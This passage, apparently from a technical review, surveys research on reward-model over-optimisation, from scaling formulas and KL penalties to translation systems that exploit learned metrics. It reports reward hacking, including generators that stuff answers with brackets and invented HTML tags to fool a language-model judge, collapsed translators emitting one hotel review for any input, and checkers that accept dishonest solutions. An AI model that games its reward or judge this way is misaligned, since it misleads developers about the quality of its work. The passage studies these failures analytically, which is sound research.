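Single prompts are as erratic as the riddle, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. The gold score rises, peaks and falls while predicted reward keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas for the gold score and settled on one for each method. Both use $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$, because the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

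Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting generator. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how much early optimisation raises the gold score, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the gains are lost. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

The gain at that point is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, half of what the linear term alone would give. The gold score returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence. For example, if the peak is at $d = 2$, the divergence there is 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. The gain would be gone at 16 nats, but reaching that would take about 24 million draws. Few developers would draw that many samples, so the compute required provides some protection against over-optimisation.

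For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so the peak lies at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The formula's slope is infinite at $d = 0$, and the researchers say it probably doesn't hold near the start of training. Alternatives with a finite slope at $d = 0$ either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

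The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement-learning one. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula with results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 draws per prompt, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new part of the curve well. They also tested the reinforcement-learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each run and extending it, but they had already seen the later data when they chose its form. Neither formula worked for the predicted reward. It grew roughly in proportion to $d$, but fits to the early part of its curve underestimated the later values.

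As in the summarisation experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and it also needed more to over-optimise. A budget in nats that suits one method is therefore a poor guide for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against predicted reward instead of divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed more predicted reward to match best-of-n, but then peaked at a higher gold score.

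### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted all sizes, and only $\beta$ shrank as the models grew. Since the peak lies at $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, a modest drop in $\beta$ moves it to a much larger divergence. If $\alpha/\beta$ rises from 3 to 4, the divergence at the peak increases 7.4-fold.

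More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. A model trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686 on new pairs, where guessing gives 0.693. Going over the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The researchers had expected larger reward models to pass the threshold with less data, as some of OpenAI's other internal results suggested, but here they did not.

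The size of the generator had little effect on over-optimisation. A generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same divergence. The gap between predicted and gold score was also nearly the same, so the larger generator did not exploit the reward model more. However, this comparison covers only two sizes.

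### Why random noise does not explain the fall

Imperfect scores lead to disappointment even when the errors are pure noise, which is the regressional effect from the first section. Suppose that true reward $r$ and error $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$. We want the average true reward among outputs with a given predicted reward $\hat r = r + e$. Let

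$$k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

The difference $r - k\hat r$ has covariance $\sigma^2 - k(\sigma^2 + \tau^2) = 0$ with $\hat r$. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so knowing $\hat r$ tells us nothing about this difference, and its average stays at zero. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,\hat r.$$

If the error has three times the variance of the true reward, only a quarter of any gain in predicted reward is a gain in true reward. But under these assumptions the fraction is always positive, so raising predicted reward always raises true reward.

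The measured curves do turn down, so the errors must be of another kind. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise accounts for the shortfall in the early slope, and that the later decline, described by the $\beta$ term, comes mostly from outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. On that reading, larger reward models have a smaller $\beta$ because they score unfamiliar outputs more accurately.

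### When a KL penalty gives no protection

If unfamiliar outputs are the problem, one possible remedy is to penalise the generator for moving away from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that whether this is enough depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

In the favourable case, error and true reward are independent and both have light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. The penalised optimum multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, which is the product of $e^{r/\lambda}$ and $e^{e/\lambda}$. As long as both factors have finite averages, independence means that the second doesn't affect the distribution of true reward. The generator therefore gets the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same $\lambda$, although the errors increase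 its divergence and inflate the predicted reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if true reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

With heavy tails the protection disappears. Suppose a generator keeps its old behaviour except that it produces outputs with a score above some large $t$ with probability $c/t$. Those outputs alone add at least $c$ to the average score. If the reference generator produced them with probability $q(t)$, the change costs roughly

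$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)} \ \text{ nats}.$$

For an exponential tail, $\log(1/q(t))$ grows in proportion to $t$, so the KL divergence stays near $c$ however large $t$ becomes. For a heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases. If $q(t) = t^{-3}$, a generator can raise its average score by 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats, by producing outputs that score above a million once in every 100,000 answers. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same increase would require at least 50 nats.

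A generator can therefore have an enormous predicted reward and almost no divergence, yet produce outputs no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such generators exist, but not that training will find them. They think it is likely in several settings, including when developers cap the divergence or steer it towards a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. To raise its predicted reward without more divergence, a generator can make its exploits more extreme, but it must then either exploit less often or let the quality of its answers fall. Once the average predicted reward is large, the generator gains much more predicted reward by letting quality fall. Capping the reward removes the problem, but it can introduce a new error where extreme values are real, as with the profits of a trading system.

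They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling. The score distributions looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that fool the reward model, but a generator that used the best one in 1% of its answers would gain less than 0.03 in average score, at a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model.

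If errors have light tails, and light tails are harmless, the fall in the gold score in OpenAI's experiments needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues point to the other assumption, that errors are independent of true reward. In their example, true reward is normally distributed and the reward model is exactly right except on middling outputs, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds noise that averages zero. The highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs whose errors happen to be large and positive. However strict the selection, average true reward cannot rise above 1.

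If errors are independent of quality, selecting outputs by a threshold on predicted reward can't make them worse on average than unselected ones, because a better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass. At worst, average quality falls back to its level without selection. When the selected outputs are worse than unselected ones, the reward model's largest overestimates must be on bad outputs, like output C in the first section's example.

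In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the heavy-tailed case in actual training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against a small reward model and used a stronger one as the gold standard. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This makes the largest scores much larger but leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so it would not have affected best-of-n. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed.

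Zhang and colleagues had better results with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily. Under a given limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2, the best generator weights outputs scoring above a threshold $t$ in proportion to $\hat r - t$ and gives the rest zero weight. An error in the score then raises an output's weight in proportion to the error, whereas under the KL penalty it multiplies the weight exponentially. They acknowledge that the heavy tails were artificial and that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

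### Does the penalty help in practice?

In their one experiment with a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same divergence. A stronger penalty only made a run settle closer to its starting point, which had the same effect as stopping it early. At a given divergence, penalised runs had a higher predicted reward than unpenalised ones but no higher gold score, so the gap between the two measures was wider. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

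A penalty is likely to help little because training still maximises the same faulty score, over a smaller set of generators. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL constraint limits how far the generator may move but "does not repair the proxy itself".

Later experiments found more benefit from the KL penalty, at least for learned rewards. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared training with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with their own penalty on the size of the gradient. They used small Qwen models and three sources of reward: a reward model trained on comparisons, a language model that judged answers to school mathematics problems, and a program that checked the same kind of answers.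 They reported win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, for the reward model and true accuracy for mathematics.

| Source of reward | Generator size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
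| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Checking program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Checking program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped with both kinds of learned judge, but made no difference or did harm with the checking program. In the worst case, the larger generator's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when it was trained against the language-model judge without a penalty. Generators in these runs filled their answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the judge rewarded these answers even though it was given the correct one.

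The reward-model results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a penalty does no more than early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early, based on win rates on the training prompts, and the penalised runs still did better. But the models, the algorithm and the judge all differed from OpenAI's, so each finding may hold in its own setting.

Another of their experiments shows how much the details of training matter. They periodically replaced the frozen reference generator with the current one, which reset the penalty to zero. In theory this is equivalent to using a weaker penalty, since each round multiplies the probabilities by another $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, and after $i$ rounds the result is the optimum for $\lambda/i$. In practice it worked much better. On the Reddit summaries from the previous section, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries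 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed penalty, according to a gold reward model. No single penalty strength matched the resets. The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, which these runs evidently did not.

Their explanation is that false high scores tend to be narrow peaks, where a small change in the output changes the score sharply, while real quality varies more gradually. A large gradient is a sign of such a peak, and both the resets and the gradient penalty move training towards flatter regions. This explanation does not cover a reward model that is wrong over a wide, flat region, where the gradient penalty could make the problem worse.

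When a checking program supplies the reward, a KL penalty can also preserve dishonest solutions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies checkers that accept some of these solutions along with correct ones. In one of its experiments, training on many prompts together suppressed the dishonest solutions on its own, but a strong KL penalty cancelled the improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the generator close to its initial mix of honest and dishonest solutions, which helps only if training would otherwise make that mix worse.

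### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), described in the previous section, trains the generator on the comparisons and never queries a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same rise and fall.

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Besides DPO, they used two related methods with different loss functions: IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected output, and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. They ran each method with seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened and divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. In many of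 the runs with a weak penalty, the generator performed best after a quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

IPO over-optimised less than the other methods, and hardly at all with the largest model. The smallest model did worst, reaching high divergences and declining almost at once. Generator size made little difference in OpenAI's experiments, but there the reward model was a separate network whose size stayed fixed. In DPO the same network is both generator and reward model, so a smaller generator also means a weaker reward model.

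OpenAI's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. A quadratic in $d$, which OpenAI had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they do not determine the exact shape of the curve.

The familiar bias towards longer summaries also appeared, especially in the smaller models, but correcting for length did not remove the hump. The usual training statistics did not predict over-optimisation either. For DPO and SLiC, a generator's accuracy at ranking pairs of summaries by its implied scores was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries it wrote.

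Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared outputs change relative to each other. For example, a prompt might have three possible outputs, where one rater preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody rated the third. If the reference generator gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever they stay equal, so probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 do as well as 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The loss therefore allows training to favour the unrated output, even though nothing in the data supports it.

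In a small artificial task, a network learned from a single comparison between two sequences. All three methods gave substantial probability to sequences absent from the data and lowered the probability of the two compared sequences. A separate reward model can also score unseen outputs wrongly, but those errors do harm only if the generator learns to produce the outputs. With DPO, the score is computed from the generator's own probabilities, so a wrong score for an unseen output means the generator already has the wrong probability of producing it.

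### How much optimisation a dataset can support

All these results suggest stopping at some divergence, and none says how that divergence should depend on the amount of data. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no tidy formula for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows like

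$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

They derive it from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible outputs, each with an independent, normally distributed true reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. The reference generator picks among relevant outputs without regard to reward. The optimised generator may use the comparisons in any way it likes, but must stay within $K$ nats. Its average gain $\Delta$ over the reference then satisfies

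$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound has two halves, and one calculation serves for both. For the divergence half, they use a standard inequality that holds for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

Let $P$ be the optimised generator, $Q$ the reference, and $f = s(r-\mu)$ for some positive number $s$. Under the reference generator $r$ is normal, so the last term is at most $s^2\sigma^2/2$. This gives $s\Delta \le K + s^2\sigma^2/2$, and therefore

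$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{s} + \frac{s\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This minimum is proportional to $d = \sqrt{K}$, like the linear term in OpenAI's best-of-n formula.

For the data half, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. Nothing is known about any other output, so its expected reward is just the average, $\mu$. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of $Z$, the largest excess over $\mu$ among the relevant compared outputs, or zero if none is above average. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

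$$\mathbb{E}[e^{sZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{s^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and using $s\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log\mathbb{E}[e^{sZ}]$ gives the same expression as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$.

A generator can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ outputs once uses all $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. Choosing the best relevant output from that ranking achieves a gain that depends on $\log\sqrt{M}$, while the bound depends on $\log M$. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the bound for large budgets. Aouad and colleagues prove that noisy labels leave the growth rate unchanged.

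The divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws. The gain grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

To test the formula, the researchers repeated OpenAI's design on a larger scale. The gold model was a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A Qwen3 generator wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and the researchers grouped them into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses, enough for best-of-$n$ up to about 8 nats. They recorded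 the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any $n$. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same 8,192 responses by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ to imitate penalised training.

The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold score each formula explained, in four of the ten settings. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Proxy size (parameters) | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
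|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, but the case for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. The statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but could not separate the two forms for the smallest proxy. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The two forms are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range $\sqrt{\log M}$ is nearly a straight line when plotted against $\log M$.

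The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also used the gold score to find the best $n$ for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model cannot do. The assumption that rewards are normally distributed failed on all four prompts they examined, where the scores were skewed towards low values. They collected no human labels and did not train a generator by gradient steps, the method that used the most divergence in OpenAI's experiments.

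The theory also does not explain why the gold score falls. It limits what the best possible use of $M$ comparisons can achieve, and a generator that used them that well would level off once it had learned all it could from them. For the score to fall, the reward model must be scoring unfamiliar outputs in ways the comparisons do not support.

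## Translation systems trained on learned quality metrics

Translation researchers first built their reward models as metrics, to compare systems cheaply. BLEU, the best-known older metric, counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation written by a person. It gives low scores to correct paraphrases and can give a high score to a translation in which one wrong word reverses the meaning. A learned metric replaces the counting with a neural network fitted to human ratings. BLEURT, released in 2020, is a version of the language model BERT that scores a translation against its reference. It was trained first on synthetic sentence pairs, to predict BLEU and other automatic signals, and then on human ratings from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation.

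### Minimum risk training

A common way to train a translation generator on such a metric is minimum risk training. For each source sentence $x$ with reference translation $y^*$, the current generator proposes a short list of candidates $S(x)$. Training then minimises the expected cost over the list:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y^*)\in D}\ \sum_{y\in S(x)} \tilde\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\Delta(y,y^*), \qquad \tilde\pi_\theta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\sum_{y'\in S(x)}\pi_\theta(y'|x)}.$$

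Here $\Delta$ is the cost of a candidate, for example its BLEURT score with the sign reversed. If we write $\hat r = -\Delta$ and $\bar r$ for the average score under $\tilde\pi_\theta$, the downhill direction for one sentence is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{R} = \sum_{y\in S(x)} \tilde\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x).$$

This is the reward gradient from the first section, with the list's own average as the baseline.

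### Better coverage into English, hotel reviews into German

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, asked whether training on BLEURT improves translations or only produces meaningless text that scores well. They trained generators to translate into English from four languages. To save memory, they replaced the risk with a simpler loss that uses only two of ten candidate translations, those with the highest and lowest BLEURT scores. This loss trains the generator to score the first above the second by a set margin.

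For three of the languages, paid crowd workers also compared the trained generator's translations with the original's on adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency, and coverage (whether anything is missing).

| Into English from | BLEU before and after | BLEURT before and after | Adequacy better / worse | Coverage better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.2 → 28.9 | 0.167 → 0.195 | 21% / 19% | 23% / 12% |
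| Romanian | 34.1 → 34.2 | 0.069 → 0.077 | – | – |
| Russian | 34.2 → 33.1 | 0.086 → 0.155 | 26% / 19% | 25% / 18% |
| Japanese | 28.8 → 20.8 | 0.154 → 0.202 | 26% / 29% | 22% / 20% |

BLEU fell for three of the four languages, but coverage improved for every language the researchers tested. They also read 40 translations on which the two metrics strongly disagreed, with BLEURT up and BLEU down, and found 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse.

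The human evidence is limited, however. With 50 sentences per language, the combined lead in adequacy (24% to 22%) is about three sentences, and the lead in coverage is about nine. Generators trained on a smoothed version of BLEU beat the original by more on adequacy (26% to 16%), although they narrowly lost to the BLEURT-trained ones in direct comparison. The workers mostly judged against the reference translation because few could read the source. The study gives good evidence that the generator had not started producing nonsense, but weaker evidence that BLEURT was the better training target.

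In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training with 12 candidates per sentence, six metrics and six translation directions. The English-to-German output collapsed, with BLEURT rising by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. Whatever the source sentence, the generator often produced a clumsy hotel review beginning "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens", roughly "location of the hotel was basically excellent". The review also calls the staff "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word like "help-helpful". One version appeared 689 times in a test set of 3,003 sentences, and another, differing by one capital letter, appeared 386 times.

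BLEURT scores in this version lie mostly between 0 and 1. The hotel review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such sentences universal translations, because they score highly against any reference.

BARTScore, which rates a translation by the probability a language model assigns it, was even more vulnerable. Training on it ruined the translations in five of the six directions. The most frequent German-to-English output was "Mallorca!" over and over. Training on BLEU or BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using BERT's internal representations, changed little. Training on COMET or UniTE, two learned metrics built on a different language model, lowered BLEU scores but mostly raised scores on the other of the two. The researchers detected faults by comparing metrics, and they acknowledge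 that this method would miss any fault the metrics share.

They trace the hotel reviews to the English–German training data, which contained many similar ones. This may explain why the generator produced hotel reviews in particular, but not why BLEURT overrated them. Training on BLEURT also collapsed for English–Chinese translation, where the data came from another corpus.

Both of their remedies, which they tested from English to German, bring back some attention to individual words. One mixes the risk with the ordinary imitation loss:

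$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}.$$

With $w$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the learned metrics rose while BLEU and BERTScore held steady. Stopping the unmixed training before it collapsed gave larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but lowered BLEU and BERTScore. The other remedy combines BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. With BLEURT and COMET combined, COMET and UniTE scores both rose by about 14.5%.

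Either combination also stopped the repetition. After training on BLEURT alone, the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With a second metric it was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences. That rules out a universal translation, but no human raters checked whether the new translations were better than the original generator's.

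### Why the two studies differ

The translation direction explains most of the difference. Shu and colleagues translated only into English, and in the later study, training on BLEURT did not collapse in that direction either.

| Direction | Training steps to highest BLEURT | Change in BLEURT | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 5,750 | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
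| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0% | −97% | −349% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | −51% | −8% |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +1.7% | −7% | +12% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3% | −4% | +1% |
| German to English | 100 | +0.4% | −1% | +3% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative.)

Both studies included German to English, using data from the same WMT collection and the same standard network design. The losses differed, but in both studies BLEU was slightly lower and there was no collapse. The gentler loss used in 2021 is therefore not needed to explain why no universal translations appeared in that study. Shu and colleagues used the original BLEURT-Base, while the later study used BLEURT-20, which also scores other languages. But BLEURT-20 was also stable for translation into English, so the weakness seems to lie in how it scores German and Chinese, and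 to some extent Finnish.

The amount of optimisation also differed between the two directions. BLEURT stopped improving after a few hundred steps for translation into English, but kept rising for thousands of steps for translation into German. Both groups kept the version of the generator with the highest BLEURT score on validation data. From English to German, this selected the collapsed generator, because the rule protects against overfitting but not against a faulty metric. The 2021 loss might have limited the damage there, because it stops updating the generator once the margin is reached. Neither study tested that loss on translation into a language other than English.

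### Choosing among candidates instead

Translation systems can also use a metric to re-rank candidates. Some metrics need only the source sentence and the translation, a task known as quality estimation, and with these, re-ranking is plain best-of-n. BLEURT and similar metrics need a reference, which does not exist for a new sentence. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) re-ranking gets around this by treating the candidates as references for one another:

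$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y\in S(x)}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y, y_j),$$

where $u$ is the metric and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the candidates. The average estimates how well $y$ would score against a translation drawn at random from the generator, so the method picks a consensus translation. With 128 candidates this takes 16,384 comparisons, against 128 scores for quality estimation.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and compared many metrics for selecting among them. Compared with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, selecting with the learned metric MetricX cut the average MetricX error from 1.58 to 0.66. The score on XCOMET-XXL, a metric from another family, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, while sentence-level BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

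Human raters then marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations selected with a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding, and from Chinese to English, those selected with MetricX were significantly worse. Translations selected by their average rank across several metrics were better than those from greedy decoding.

In one Chinese passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it has not but can go out that afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. MetricX scored it better than the accurate greedy translation, but two other metrics scored it worse. MBR with a metric like MetricX does not use the source sentence, so a fluent mistake that recurs among the candidates can be selected.

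Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected with one metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from better fluency, and that because modern generators are already fluent, the metric's errors now outweigh any remaining benefit. Only one person rated each translation in their study, so the consistency of the ratings is unknown.

### Judging by a metric that nobody optimised

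Researchers often guard against inflated scores by evaluating with a different metric from the one they optimised. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. In the previous section's model of normally distributed quality and error, only a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of any gain in predicted reward is real. Now add a second metric whose errors are also independent of quality, have the same variance $\tau^2$, and have correlation $\rho$ with the first metric's errors. For each point gained on the first metric through selection, the second rises on average by

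$$\frac{\sigma^2+\rho\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

If $\rho = 0$, the second metric measures the true gain. If $\rho = 0.5$ and the two variances are equal, quality rises by 0.5 and the second metric rises by 0.75, so the second metric overstates the improvement by half.

Learned metrics probably share errors, since many have similar designs and training data. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) examined individual translations chosen from 20 candidates. When they used COMET to select English-to-Chinese translations, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEURT fell slightly and chrF, which counts shared character sequences, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction for about 63% of translations, but for about a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. COMET's scores were distorted in the same way relative to human ratings.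 Selecting with BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores, though less strongly.

MintAdjust corrects the inflated score of the metric used to select translations. It learns to predict that metric's score from many other metrics, using translations that the selecting metric did not influence, and then replaces the inflated score with the prediction. On human-rated data from WMT24, it ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. The correction still depends on the other metrics not sharing the selecting metric's fault.

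### What systems of 2025 and 2026 report

Tencent trained its 7-billion-parameter translation model with GRPO, using XCOMET-XXL and scores from the language model DeepSeek-V3 as rewards. According to the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), outputs became repetitive late in training, so the team added a repetition penalty. It also rewarded correct terminology, which XCOMET may not capture well. On translation between Mandarin and Chinese minority languages, the model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on XCOMET-XXL (0.608 vs. 0.581) but lower on CometKiwi, which was not a training reward (0.416 vs. 0.542).

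The report also claims first place in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT25, but those places are from the automatic ranking. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that re-rank, and said that human evaluation would replace those scores. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of the human evaluation. The table shows five of the pairs in which Tencent's entry came first automatically. Ranks are ranges because some systems were statistically tied, and human translations count as an entry.

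| From English to | Human rank of Tencent's entry | Its human score (0–100) | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training signal caused the discrepancy. The automatic ranking included a smaller version of XCOMET and two language models prompted in much the same way as Tencent's judge. Egyptian Arabic is a special case because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, an error that quality-estimation metrics are likely to miss. Although the automatic scores overstated its quality, Tencent's entry was still the best system in the category for open models of up to 20 billion parameters, winning ten language pairs there.

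Tencent's next report, the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), still compares systems on XCOMET-XXL. On the WMT25 test set, the new model scores 0.616 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scores 0.551. The previous model, which was trained on this metric, also outscores Gemini, with 0.602, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system people would prefer.

Other developers have changed the reward. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), training only on COMET-type metrics made BLEU fall rapidly as the generator began producing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. The researchers therefore added BLEU to the reward. Not every such metric rewards copying, though. When the WMT25 organisers tested CometKiwi-XL, it scored an untranslated source text at 0.23 and a reference translation at 0.55. *Mending the Holes* (2026) uses a quality-estimation reward and adds checks that the output is in the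 right language and that its words correspond to those in the source.

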